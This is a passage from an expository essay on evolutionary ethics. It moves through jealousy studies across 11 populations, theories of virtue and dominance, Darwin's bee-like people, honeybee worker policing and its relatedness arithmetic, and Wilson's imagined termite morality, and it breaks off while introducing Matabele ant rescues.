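Nearly all of this work used people from industrialised countries, mostly students. In *Patterns of paternal investment predict cross-cultural variation in jealous response*, Scelza and colleagues (2020) questioned 1,048 people in 11 populations, eight of them small-scale societies such as the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. When forced to choose whether sexual or emotional infidelity was worse, men were more likely than women to pick sexual infidelity in nine of the 11. In Yasawa, in Fiji, slightly more women than men picked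 it, and among the Tsimane of Bolivia everybody did. Most women picked emotional infidelity in only four populations, two of which were Los Angeles and Okinawa. Tsimane women explained that a man who has sex with another woman stops caring for his children, who then fall ill, and that this would not happen if he only had feelings for her.

The researchers also asked how bad each kind of infidelity was, and a person's population predicted the answer better than their sex did. People judged sexual infidelity more harshly where fathers did more for their children, as the 1992 paper had predicted, and more mildly where affairs were common. Among the Himba of Namibia, custom permits affairs, and in an earlier study both sexes said they would not be very upset by infidelity. The permissive societies also had romantic love, and some prize love matches and lasting bonds. People tended to condemn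 a woman's infidelity more than a man's. The samples were not representative, and correlations across 11 populations cannot show that fathers' care makes people condemn affairs. Still, the pattern suggests how norms of fidelity could grow from a flexible inherited tendency that is strongest where people have the most to lose from a partner's infidelity.

These results matter more for an imagined species than the dispute over which kind of infidelity upsets men more. If fathers contributed nothing after mating, males could not waste effort on raising another male's young, and females would have no help to lose. Members of such a species might fight over mates but see nothing wrong with having several. Street also imagines humans who evolved more like bonobos and feel free to have many partners, so even a species with two sexes need not value fidelity.

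### Virtue as courtship display

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has extended Darwin's idea about women and brave husbands to kindness, generosity and fairness. A sickly peacock cannot grow and carry a large tail, so peahens that choose by the tail usually get a healthy mate. Similarly, Miller argues, only a person with something to spare can keep giving, and only a patient person can stay kind under strain, so a suitor's virtue is some evidence of health and fitness to be a parent. He thinks other theories fail to explain this behaviour. As Bracanović summarises his reasons in *Mating Intelligence, Moral Virtues, and Methodological Vices*, moral traits seem too burdensome for ordinary natural selection to favour, too irrational to be explained as an exchange of favours, and too wide in scope to have evolved for the benefit of kin or the group.

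If Miller is right, people should admire a gift for how much the giver sacrifices, even when a smaller sacrifice would do more good. They often do. In the Gospel story, a poor widow's two coins count for more than the large sums rich men give. But people may also admire sacrifice because it shows that the giver cares, which matters in a friend as much as in a spouse.

Miller has made more specific predictions, which Cela-Conde, Burges and colleagues (2010) list in *Altruism and fairness*. Conspicuous virtue should peak in young adulthood, when people put most effort into finding a mate, and it should go with other signs of health. Romantic rivals should attack each other's moral failings. Bracanović doubts that any finding about men and women could count against the theory. Sexual selection usually makes the sexes differ, and Miller expects psychological differences to be greatest in abilities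 connected with mating. If researchers found that men and women differ in their moral traits, Miller could reply that men display virtue and women judge it, which is how he explains differences in the use of language. If they found no difference, he could reuse his explanation of why the sexes are equally intelligent: sons and daughters inherit the same genes, people need a trait to judge it in others, and both sexes are choosy about long-term partners. Bracanović's criticism is fair up to a point, but independent evidence supports choosiness in both sexes, and the prediction about young adults could fail whether or not men and women differ.

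Cela-Conde and colleagues raise other difficulties. Miller treats broad personality traits such as agreeableness as virtues that selection shaped, but in twin studies agreeableness and conscientiousness are among the traits that depend most on a person's surroundings. Other primates also console one another, return favours and make up after fights, so much of morality is older than human courtship. This is a smaller problem for Miller's theory than it might be, because he claims only that mate choice turned such abilities into human virtues. The theory remains a plausible explanation of why people like to be seen doing good. An asexual species might have the same wish if its members chose their friends and trading partners carefully.

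### Deference, status and resentment of bullies

Humans also descend from primates that lived in groups dominated by stronger members. In many species of monkeys and apes, dominant animals take food and mates from weaker ones. A weak animal that always fights back gets hurt and still loses, so selection favours recognising who is stronger and giving way. In people, this tendency may appear as embarrassment in front of a superior or a sense that one ought to obey. High-ranking animals often have more offspring, so selection also favours wanting to rise in rank.

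An animal that has to put up with a bully when alone can gain by joining others against him. Two or three male chimpanzees sometimes bring down a rival who could beat any one of them. Selection could then favour resentment, which leads an animal to remember ill-treatment and act on it when allies appear. A chimpanzee may want only to be rid of this bully, or to take his place. Once such animals can talk, they can agree that nobody should behave as he did.

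The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks something like this happened among humans. In many small societies, no one can give orders, and anthropologists had usually attributed this to circumstances such as having little property to fight over. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm surveyed published descriptions of 48 small-scale societies to see what people did when someone tried to take charge. They criticised or mocked him, or ignored his orders. If that failed, they might move away without him or drive him out, and some groups killed men they could not restrain. The anthropologist Richard Lee had reported that the !Kung of the Kalahari greet a hunter who has killed a large animal by complaining about how thin it is. One man told Lee that a young hunter who brings in a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so they belittle his meat to cool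 him down.

Boehm concluded that people in these societies still want to dominate. The ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to rule them, an arrangement he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. On this view, people settle for equality because each would like to be in charge but dislikes being ruled even more. Maintaining equality takes constant effort, which would explain why it is lost so easily when a leader acquires soldiers or a store of grain.

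The survey shows that people in many places act deliberately against would-be rulers. It is weaker evidence about human ancestors, since modern hunters have long lived beside farmers and states, and some foragers, such as those of the north-west coast of North America, had nobles and slaves. In many egalitarian societies, equality was mainly among adult men. Resentment of bullies can explain why men resisted a chief, but it does not by itself explain why anyone came to think that women or outsiders deserved equal treatment, since people who cared only about not being dominated could be content to dominate others.

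People also defer to those who cannot hurt them. *The Evolution of Prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes *dominance*, which rests on force or the threat of it, from *prestige*, which people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. It explains prestige by the way humans learn. A novice can copy the best hunter by staying close to him, but the hunter has no reason to put up with imitators unless he gets something in return, so novices give him gifts, praise and small services. On this account, people avoid a bully's eye and keep their distance, but seek out someone they admire and watch that person closely.

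Other apes clearly have dominance, while prestige in this sense requires skills worth years of imitation. One person can have both, such as a famous surgeon whom the nurses fear. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, had small groups of strangers solve a problem together and then rate one another. Members rated as dominant and members rated as prestigious both influenced the group's decision. Human respect for authority therefore seems to mix fear with admiration, and only the fear has to come from fights over rank.

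### Taking away sexes and rank

Members of a species that reproduced without sex or mates but still raised its young would have no reason to develop romantic love, sexual jealousy or rules about adultery. Marriage, legitimacy, chastity and gender roles would mean nothing to them. If parents and young were genetically identical, selection would also produce much less conflict between them. Some jealousy might remain, since children compete for a parent's attention and friends can resent a new friend.

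The results would be different in a species that reproduced sexually but had no separate sexes. Every garden snail makes both eggs and sperm, and mates with others. Intelligent snails would have no division of work by sex, but they would still mix their genes, so parents and children would still have conflicting interests. If they raised their young in pairs, a snail could be unsure whether it had fathered its partner's eggs, and might come to value fidelity.

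A species would lack rank contests only if its ancestors gained little by fighting one another for position, perhaps because no individual could keep others away from food or mates. Such a species would probably lack the urge to submit and the feeling of humiliation, and might not understand why people die for their honour. It might not value liberty much either, because it never had dominant members to resent. Its members could still admire experts and compete for admiration if they learned from one another.

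Attachment to the young does not depend on sexes or rank, so a species without either would probably still have it if its young needed care. Gratitude and anger at cheats do not depend on them either, and would probably persist if the same individuals met often enough to exchange favours. Such a species could also care about individual welfare, since a parent can want a sick child to recover without feeling jealousy or resenting superiors.

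Subtracting values in this way assumes that each has only one possible source. The voles that lacked an oxytocin receptor still bonded, which suggests that this assumption can fail even for a single hormone. Humans may have come to value equality largely by resisting bullies, for example, but a parent with several children may also decide that none of them matters more than the others, and then ask whether the same is true of other people's children. Beings that had never known a bully could come to value equality that way, but they would be less likely to think of limiting a ruler's power and might be slow to recognise a tyrant.

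## Honeybees: Darwin's argument that bee-like people would have bee-like duties

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argues that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, though not the same conscience as ours. As "an extreme case", he imagines people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

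Darwin expects bee-like people to have a conscience because, like humans, they would sometimes follow a passing impulse over a more lasting one and regret it afterwards. Through what he calls an "inward monitor", they would feel that they ought to have followed the other impulse. Their conscience would work like a human's, but they would approve of different acts. Darwin compares this to the sense of beauty, which he thinks various animals have although they admire very different things.

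Darwin does not make clear how much of human nature he means to change. Lillehammer (2010), in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, notes that the passage does not separate circumstances inside the individual from those outside. Ordinary babies raised in a human hive would still inherit human evaluative tendencies, and might grow up to find killing brothers unbearable. People whose ancestors had lived like bees for millions of years would inherit other tendencies. Darwin's talk of instincts suggests that he meant the second case, which is also the one relevant to how ancestry shapes values.

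### Cobbe's objection and the replies

The Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe had persuaded Darwin to read Kant while he was writing the book. In April 1871 she attacked its account of morality in her essay *Darwinism in Morals*. She accepted that duties vary. In a world where nobody needed food, she wrote, nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She compared moral principles to the axioms of geometry. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of the rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a field to find out whether it is such a triangle. In the same way, she argued, we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, but learn by experience what our neighbour needs.

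Cobbe objected that no one could extend benevolence far enough to cover what worker bees do to drones, the males of the hive. Darwin's intelligent bee would have a different principle, rather than a familiar one applied in strange circumstances, and her conscience would reward her for obeying it. Cobbe had supposed that the human conscience, for all its errors, was directed toward one true morality. If Darwin was right, it could favor any principle and be equally trustworthy. According to Stone's *Darwinism and Morality in Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904)*, this mattered to Cobbe partly because she thought evolution had probably disposed people to compete and to trample on the weak. A morality that also came from evolution could hardly resist those dispositions.

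As evidence, she claimed that although many peoples had killed infants and the old for thousands of years because they found it useful, none had come to feel proud of it as a duty. Her examples, from Tierra del Fuego and China, were hearsay of the kind that Victorians often repeated about foreigners. Her claim is also too sweeping, since Aristotle wanted a law forbidding parents to rear deformed children. But his proposal does not show that Greek parents felt guilty if they kept such a child, as Darwin's bee would if she spared a brother.

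Cobbe also argued that Darwin had not explained remorse. You would feel regret if you accidentally caused a friend's death at sea while trying to help, but you would feel remorse for the rest of your life if you had deliberately withheld the means of safety out of jealousy. Cobbe thought Darwin had explained only pity for the victim, which both cases involve. This is unfair to him, because only in the second case did a passing impulse defeat a lasting one. Her stronger objection was that people who feel remorse often want to be punished. Darwin's theory predicts discomfort and a wish to have acted otherwise, but it is hard to see why it would predict a wish to suffer.

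Darwin first replied to Cobbe through a letter his wife Emma wrote on 14 April 1871. He believed that among intelligent bees the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would "still hold sovereign sway". In the second edition of his book he repeated that the bee's instincts had developed for the good of the community. Cobbe had also warned that his theory would destroy human virtue if it were generally accepted. He answered that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weakly founded.

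Darwin's reply nearly fits Cobbe's own view, since she allowed that one principle could require different acts in different worlds. But they disagreed about what the principle was. Cobbe thought benevolence was owed to each neighbour, which would include a drone. Someone who cares only for the good of the community can have a drone killed and feel that nothing was owed to him. They therefore differed on whether a creature needs concern for individual welfare to have a morality at all, and Darwin's answer implies that it does not.

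The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's essay in 1872. He thought Darwin's example harmless, because it showed only that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But he doubted Darwin's prediction, and felt sure that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the hive's numbers. Their different standards of right may explain his doubt. As Lillehammer describes them, Sidgwick wanted the greatest happiness, while Darwin wanted the greatest number of individuals in full health and vigour. On Sidgwick's standard, a starving drone's misery is a reason against evicting him, even if the hive is stronger without him.

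Darwin disagreed, citing female infanticide among humans as evidence that intelligence did not guarantee mildness. Lillehammer points out that this creates a problem for Darwin's reply to Cobbe. If the good of the community justifies what bees do, it would also justify infanticide, unless infanticide did the community no good, which Darwin did not try to show. Darwin had explained how a creature might come to think killing right, which is enough for predicting what bees' descendants would value, but he had not said when killing would be right.

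The politician John Morley raised a difficulty that affects Darwin's prediction. In a letter of 1871, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he told Darwin that communities also select ideals through laws, opinion and custom, and that these pass from one generation to the next "in the air" rather than from father to son. Intelligent bees with such traditions could become gentler or harsher without any change in their instincts.

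### What honeybees do to drones and rival queens

Darwin was roughly right about drones. A drone gathers no food, and his main use to his relatives is to mate with a queen from another colony. Workers feed the drones, most of which are their brothers, through spring and summer. When nectar runs short, usually in autumn, the workers stop feeding them, bite them and drag them to the entrance. The drones starve or die of cold outside, and workers sting them less often than popular accounts suggest.

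Whether workers evict drones depends on how useful the drones are. A colony often keeps its drones much longer if it has lost its queen or has a young queen that has not yet mated, and a colony with plenty of food may do the same. Hamilton's rule explains the eviction without reference to hatred. A drone in autumn has almost no chance of mating, so the benefit of feeding him, b, is close to zero, while the honey he eats could keep workers alive until spring. Selection would not favor feeding him however closely related he was.

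Bees that could plan, like Sidgwick's superior bee, might store more honey, or build fewer of the large cells in which the queen lays drone eggs, and so have fewer brothers to evict. They would have a reason to do this if killing took effort or upset them. But whether they would give up anything to spare the drones would depend on whether they cared about drones that were no longer useful.

The timing of the killing also poses a problem for Darwin's theory of conscience. Workers look after drones for months and turn on them for only a few weeks. If the impulse to feed a brother were the lasting one, a bee who remembered evicting him might feel remorse. Darwin could answer that devotion to the colony lasts all year and that the eviction serves it. But the bee would then have to understand that the eviction serves the colony, and a bee who can understand that can also ask whether there is another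 way to serve it.

His claim about queens is less accurate. In *On the Origin of Species* he had already asked readers to admire the queen's "savage instinctive hatred" of her daughters, but a honeybee mother seldom fights an adult daughter. When a colony is about to divide, the workers raise several new queens, and the old queen usually leaves with a swarm before the first of them emerges. The young queens, which are sisters, then kill one another. The first to emerge stings some of the others through the walls of their cells and fights any that are already out. When workers replace a failing queen, mother and daughter sometimes lay eggs in the same hive for weeks.

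Worker bees do interfere when queens try to kill their rivals. Before a swarm, workers keep the old queen away from the cells where her daughters are growing. If the colony is strong enough to send out a second swarm, they also protect some of the young queens still in their cells from the one that has emerged, and feed them through slits. Once no more swarms are going to leave, the workers let the surviving queens fight.

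In an 1874 letter, also quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin wrote that the lower social animals might be said to have an obligation not to kill each other habitually, and mothers an obligation to protect their young, because the species could not live in society otherwise. Honeybees live in society even though they kill nestmates every year and the queen leaves all care of her young to the workers.

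### Relatedness in a honeybee colony

Honeybees are *haplodiploid*, meaning that males develop from unfertilised eggs and females from fertilised ones. A drone has no father and only one set of chromosomes, so he passes the same full set of genes to every daughter.

Any gene in a worker has a 1/2 chance of having come from her father, in which case a full sister certainly has it too. It has a 1/2 chance of having come from her mother, in which case the sister has it with probability 1/2. Relatedness between full sisters is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A brother has none of the father's genes, so the worker's relatedness to him is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If she had a son, he would carry half her genes, so her relatedness to him would be 1/2.

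Hamilton suggested that the figure of 3/4 might help to explain why sterile workers have evolved so often among ants, bees and wasps, since a female can be more closely related to her sisters than to her own daughters. Her low relatedness to her brothers offsets much of this advantage. A worker who raised equal numbers of sisters and brothers would have an average relatedness to them of 1/2, the same as to her own young. Honeybees present a further problem. A queen typically mates with a dozen or more drones early in life, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters, who share only a mother and have a relatedness of 1/4.

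Young queens fight even when they are full sisters. Suppose the sister who inherits the colony will have 100 offspring and the other will have none. A queen who kills her rival gains those 100. She loses the equivalent of 75 of her own offspring through the dead sister if they had the same father, and 25 if they did not, so selection favours the killing either way.

Workers have a quieter conflict. They cannot mate, but most have working ovaries and could lay unfertilised eggs, which would become drones. Consider a worker who finds a male egg that another worker has laid. The egg is the son of a full sister, to whom she is related by 3/8, or of a half-sister, to whose son she is related by 1/8. If the queen mated with k males, and each fathered an equal share of the workers, two workers have the same father with a probability of 1/k. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

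(1/k) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/k) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

The table compares this with her relatedness to the other males that the colony could raise.

| Male | Queen mated once (k = 1) | Queen mated twice (k = 2) | Queen mated ten times (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen's son (her brother) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son, on average | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

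When the queen has mated with only one male, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers, so she has no genetic reason to stop her sisters from laying. When the queen has had ten mates, a worker's relatedness is 0.15 to her sisters' sons and 0.25 to her brothers, so she gains if she eats another worker's egg and the colony raises a brother in its place. The two values are equal when the queen has had two mates. Above that number, relatedness alone favours *worker policing*, in which workers destroy eggs laid by other workers or attack the workers that lay them. But a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5 however many mates the queen has had, so each worker can gain both by laying eggs herself and by preventing the others from doing so.

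### Do workers police one another?

The biologist Francis Ratnieks set out this argument in 1988. A year later he and Kirk Visscher tested it in *Worker Policing in the Honeybee*. They placed male eggs, some laid by queens and others by workers, in the cells of colonies that had a queen. After 24 hours about 2% of the worker-laid eggs remained, compared with roughly 60% of the queen-laid ones. The workers could evidently tell the two apart, probably by smell.

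Policing is very effective in ordinary hives. Visscher later estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, yet only about one adult drone in a thousand is a worker's son. Some workers evade policing. In *Anarchy in the Beehive* (1994), Benjamin Oldroyd and colleagues described an Australian colony in which the daughters of one father produced most of the drones, although the queen was present.

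Biologists disagree about whether egg removal evolved to suppress selfish workers. Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004) found that worker-laid eggs hatched less often than queen-laid ones, and suggested that workers were just removing dead or dying eggs. Madeleine Beekman and Oldroyd replied in 2005 that workers also removed viable worker-laid eggs, so poor viability cannot be the whole explanation. The dispute matters for imagining a mind descended from bees, because egg removal could develop into either law enforcement or housekeeping.

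Comparisons between species help to show whether relatedness matters. Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller (2004) examined 50 species of ants, bees and wasps in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*. Queens produced most of the males in most of these species, whether or not workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. They concluded that policing also evolves because a colony works badly when its workers spend time laying eggs. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) then surveyed more than 100 species and found that, as predicted, policing was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Workers' sons were more common where the reverse was true. The two explanations are compatible, and efficiency could favour policing even at k = 1.

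In another 2006 paper, *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if close kinship made workers give up reproduction willingly. Fewer workers laid in species where nestmates destroyed more of their eggs, and those tended to be the species with lower relatedness. When colonies lost their queens and this policing broke down, fewer workers laid in species with higher relatedness. Kinship seems to make workers more willing to refrain from laying, but in a normal colony the near certainty that an egg will be eaten has a stronger effect. Ten species is a small sample, though the reversal in queenless colonies is hard to explain in any other way.

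The same problem arises over who becomes a queen. A honeybee larva becomes a queen only if workers put her in a large cell and feed her richly, so she does not control her caste. In *Melipona*, a genus of tropical stingless bees, each female larva grows up in a sealed cell with enough food to become either a queen or a worker. Up to about a fifth of the females become queens, far more than the colonies can use, and workers kill nearly all of them soon after they emerge. In this respect Darwin's bee-like people would resemble *Melipona* more than honeybees, except that in *Melipona* the young queens' sisters do most of the killing and their mothers do very little.

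### What a policed species might think right

Honeybee workers die for the colony, since a worker who stings a mammal usually tears out part of her own body with the sting. Writers who imagine a hive morality usually give its members this devotion and no desires of their own, but honeybee workers also have ovaries, and some lay eggs. An intelligent species with this inheritance might feel a strong pull to serve the colony, a weaker pull to have a child in secret, and anger at anyone else who did so.

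That mixture of devotion and temptation suits Darwin's theory better than pure devotion does. He derived conscience from a struggle between impulses, which a worker tempted to lay eggs would feel and a bee who wanted only the good of the hive would not. The strictest rules of bee-like people might concern births, much as many human rules concern property and sex. They might think it normal to inspect one another's rooms, find a wish for privacy suspicious, and praise someone who reported her own sister.

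Human hunters also police one another, according to Christopher Boehm, by mocking or driving out men who try to rule. Bees instead stop workers from breeding, so a people descended from bees could be relentless in controlling who has children and yet have no objection to being ruled.

Punishment might play a smaller part than prevention. Honeybee workers usually destroy another worker's egg and leave the mother alone, although they sometimes attack nestmates whose ovaries have developed. A Brazilian ant, *Dinoponera quadriceps*, comes closer to punishing an offender. One worker does the breeding, and when another challenges her, she smears the challenger with a chemical from her sting. Lower-ranking workers seize the marked ant and hold her, sometimes for days. Even this requires no idea of guilt, because the workers are responding to a smell, as the ants in the oleic acid experiment did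 when they carried live nestmates to the refuse pile.

Policing would not by itself make such a species care about individual welfare. Its members would have reason to track one another as possible offenders, but they could know exactly who had done what without caring how anyone's life went. Policing could still make kindness easier, because workers who cannot breed have little to gain by competing with one another, and helping a nestmate would not mean helping a rival. Real honeybees show little kindness of this sort, perhaps because a worker lives only weeks in summer and is easy to replace.

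The rules would also depend on details of mating that have nothing to do with intelligence. Workers of the aerial yellowjacket, a North American wasp, sometimes kill their mother and then lay eggs. Kevin Loope (2015) found in *Queen Killing Is Linked to High Worker-Worker Relatedness in a Social Wasp* that they did so more often in colonies where the workers were more closely related. This fits the table, in which workers with one father prefer nephews to brothers. An intelligent species of this kind might honour daughters who killed an ageing queen, while its neighbours, whose queens had mated ten times, might consider it the worst crime, even though both descended from social insects with a single queen and sterile-looking workers.

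### Street's imagined species and Wielenberg's reply

Street imagines three alternative kinds of human to support her claim that different evaluative tendencies would have led to different reflective judgements. The first kind evolved more like lions. Males often feel that the situation demands killing offspring that are not their own, and females do not hold this against them and soon accept the killers as mates. The second kind evolved more like bonobos, and they feel that all kinds of circumstances call for sex with all kinds of partners. The third kind evolved more like social insects. They have overwhelming tendencies to devote themselves to the whole community and hardly any to look after themselves, and each sees her own survival as good only insofar as it is useful to the community.

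Street's examples simplify the biology. Male lions that take over a pride kill cubs, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards, but lionesses often fight to defend their cubs, sometimes in groups. A lion-like people would probably be divided over infanticide, mainly between men and women, and might argue about it as humans argue about war. The insect-like people are too selfless, as policing shows. Street can accept both corrections because she says she needs only the general claim that different tendencies would have produced different values. Lion-like people who quarrelled over infanticide would still differ from people who nearly all condemn it. Forecasting a particular species' values requires more than Street's general claim, because a society whose members cooperate willingly may look as devoted from outside as one whose members inform on each other.

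The philosopher Erik Wielenberg doubts that such species would make moral judgements. *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* (Searle 2015) quotes his reply to Street from *Robust Ethics* (2014). Wielenberg says that lions and bonobos lack the nuclear family, and he cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's view that the bond between man and woman "sets us apart from the apes more than anything else". He takes this as some support for thinking that a species that moralises as humans do must have evolved very differently from lions or bonobos. He adds that social insects are so unlike us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature allow an insect-like species with moral thoughts.

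On Searle's account, the argument depends on childhood. Human children take years to learn what they need to know, so they need two parents and other helpers, and moral thinking grows out of that long dependence. An animal born knowing everything it needed would skip this dependence and might never discover morality. Searle objects that humans could then be the only moral species in the universe, which he finds too flattering to believe. He also imagines artificial minds that have no childhood because they pass on what they have learned by copying it. An unwelcome conclusion can still be true, so critics would do better to look for weaknesses in the evidence for Wielenberg's premise.

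Pair bonds are not sufficient for morality. Gibbons and many birds form lasting pairs and raise young together without, as far as anyone can tell, making moral judgements. Showing that pair bonds are necessary would require comparing several species that moralise, and only one is known. Bonobo young depend on their mothers for years without a father's help, so a long childhood does not require a nuclear family. If shared care matters instead, bees have more of it than humans do, since sisters raise every larva in the hive.

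Bees lack a long period of learning, although they do learn something from their elders. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2023) raised honeybees that had no experienced bees to follow before their first waggle dance, the movement a returning forager uses to indicate where food is. These bees danced less accurately, and they kept misjudging distance for the rest of their lives. This is far from moral instruction, but it shows that a hive can hand down a skill without pair bonds or parents who teach.

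Wielenberg's argument gives another reason not to picture the descendant as a modern bee with intelligence added. If bees that could think about duty needed years of teaching, older sisters might become attached to the younger ones they had taught. The changes that made moral thought possible would then also make the species less like Darwin's bees and more likely to care about particular nestmates. Those changes would not have to end the policing, though. As long as queens mated with many males, a worker would still be more closely related to her brothers than to most of her nephews, so even a worker who would grieve for a sister she had taught might destroy that sister's egg.

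## Termites and ants: Wilson's imagined ethics and how real colonies treat the sick and injured

Darwin gave his bee-like people two duties. A century later the biologist Edward O. Wilson, one of the three researchers who had dabbed oleic acid on ants, imagined a termite civilisation with a whole moral philosophy. Wilson's *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), a lecture at the University of Michigan, opens with a speech by a termite scholar. The scholar's ancestors grew to ten kilograms, evolved larger brains and learned to write in pheromones, chemicals that animals use to signal to others of their species. Termite universities teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities", and their philosophers consider the rules of right conduct "mostly self-evident and universal".

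Under these rules, termites must love darkness and hold the caste system sacred. Reproducing as a worker is evil, and so is claiming personal rights. The sick and injured should gladly let others eat them, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat". Some termite biologists suggest that these precepts only reflect how termites evolved, which makes scholars in the "termitities", the termite humanities, indignant. Wilson was making fun of a dispute he knew well, because his book *Sociobiology* (1975) had provoked similar indignation by explaining human social behaviour partly through evolution.

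### The termite code and termite biology

Most of Wilson's precepts correspond to something that living termites do.

| Precept | Behaviour of living termites |
|---|---|
| Love of darkness and of deep, fungus-filled soil | Workers of most species are blind, dry out quickly in the open and keep to nests and covered tunnels. Macrotermitine termites, the group Wilson chose, grow a fungus underground for food. |
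| Colony life amid war and trade | Neighbouring colonies often fight when they meet. The trade is Wilson's invention. |
| Sacred castes | Workers, soldiers and breeders have different bodies. Many soldiers have jaws so specialised for fighting that workers must feed them. |
| No breeding by workers | Macrotermitine workers are sterile. In several other groups, workers can still develop into breeders. |
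| Love of reproductive siblings until they mate | Workers raise winged brothers and sisters, which leave, pair up and found rival colonies. |
| Pleasure in pheromonal song | Termites lay scent trails and release chemical alarms. |
| Eating from nestmates' anuses after they shed their skin | Many wood-eating termites lose the gut microbes that digest wood each time they moult, and get new ones from a nestmate's hindgut. |
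| Being eaten when sick or injured | Termites often eat dead and injured nestmates, which recovers nitrogen, a nutrient that is scarce in wood. |

Wilson combined traits of two kinds of termite. Macrotermitine termites no longer have gut protozoa, so their descendants would be unlikely to value the meal that other termites eat after a moult to replace theirs.

The rule against breeding also makes more sense for the descendants of termites whose workers can still become breeders. A sterile macrotermitine worker has no impulse to breed, so its descendants would not need such a rule. The rejection of personal rights has no counterpart in termite behaviour. Wilson presumably inferred it from the workers' apparent devotion to the colony, but evidence from honeybees already casts doubt on that inference.

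Both sexes of termite develop from fertilised eggs, so termites are not haplodiploid. In most species, both males and females work. The king stays with the queen and keeps mating with her, often for years. If the king and queen are unrelated, a worker's relatedness to its brothers and sisters is 1/2. Intelligent termites would therefore have no genetic reason to prefer sisters, and would be unlikely to develop the sacred duty to kill brothers that Darwin imagined.

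A termite worker would be as closely related to its own young as to its siblings (1/2 in both cases), so relatedness alone does not favour staying at home. The result depends on the other terms of Hamilton's rule, which count the extra siblings raised and the offspring given up. In an invented example, a young termite that stays helps the colony raise ten more siblings, while one that leaves has a 1% chance of founding a colony and producing 500 offspring, or five on average. Staying is worth 10 × 1/2 = 5 and leaving 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, so selection favours staying. In reality, too, most young kings and queens die soon after they leave.

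Termites descend from cockroaches and evolved colony life independently of ants and bees. They show that sterile workers can evolve without bees' unusual genetic inheritance, and even in a lineage where fathers stay in the colony.

### How much of the possible range humans occupy

Wilson concludes from his fantasy that human nature and morality occupy "only a tiny section" of all possible social and moral conditions. He says that sociologists study human societies from so close up that the variety looks endless, while a zoologist who compares tens of thousands of social species can see that human societies all resemble one another.

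The comparison is good evidence about social behaviour but weaker evidence about morality, because only one of those species is known to have a morality. Wilson expects inherited tendencies to limit what a species can come to value. In his best-known phrase, "the genes hold culture on a leash", which is short for things like facial expressions and long for clothes and ritual. For example, if a culture persuaded everyone to be celibate, any inherited tendency to resist its teaching would spread. This argument rules out values that would destroy their holders, but many others could survive.

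Wilson also considered that his termites could never have existed, because civilisation might require communication by sight and sound, a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and "a mammalian as opposed to insectan" social arrangement. Every civilisation might then be roughly humanlike, and biologists could work out a universal ethics by studying how such species evolve. Wilson very much doubted this but did not explain why. We know of only one civilisation, so neither his doubt nor the hypothesis has much support.

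Seven years later Wilson was more confident. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) argue that inherited biases in mental development, which they call *epigenetic rules*, make some moral views much easier to acquire than others. Their main example is incest. Children who live closely together until about age six are rarely attracted to each other as adults, even if unrelated. Ruse and Wilson think this inhibition evolved because inbreeding produces sickly children, and that taboos merely reinforce it. A termite species might well lack the inhibition, since in some living termites, when a founding king or queen dies, their offspring take over the breeding and mate with one another or with the surviving parent.

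Ruse and Wilson then imagine aliens who consider cannibalism, incest, parricide, the love of darkness and decay, and "the mutual eating of faeces" to be highly moral. If humans had descended from different animals, they might have felt equally certain of a different morality. Ruse and Wilson conclude that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species, and that one species' code cannot be translated into another's.

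The claim about translation does not follow from their examples, which are practices rather than principles. A wood-eating termite that has just moulted may starve unless a nestmate feeds it from its own hindgut. People who learned this would probably see the feeding as a kindness, even if it disgusted them. Cannibalism has not always repelled humans. The Wari' of Brazil ate their dead until the 1960s, and in *Consuming Grief* (2001) the anthropologist Beth Conklin describes how they did so out of compassion and found it painful to think of a relative's body in the cold ground. Codes that share no principle would be harder to translate. Someone who thinks a sick person's suffering matters could understand why a termite eats the sick to save others, but not why it sees nothing regrettable in doing so.

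The philosopher Michael Ruse had already asked about alien morality in the title of a 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* The title tests moral relativity with an act that almost everyone now condemns. A species without sex would need no rule against rape, because its members could not commit it. But they could still force one another to do other things, and whether they objected would depend on whether they cared what happened to the victim.

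### How Matabele ants rescue the injured

Wilson's precept about the sick and injured is the easiest of his precepts to compare with real colonies. The best evidence comes from ants, including the termite-eating Matabele ant, *Megaponera analis*, of sub-Saharan Africa. Several times a day, a column of 200 to 500 workers marches up to 50 metres to a termite feeding site, kills as many termites as it can and carries them home. Termite soldiers fight back by biting off the ants' legs and antennae or clamping onto the ants with their jaws.

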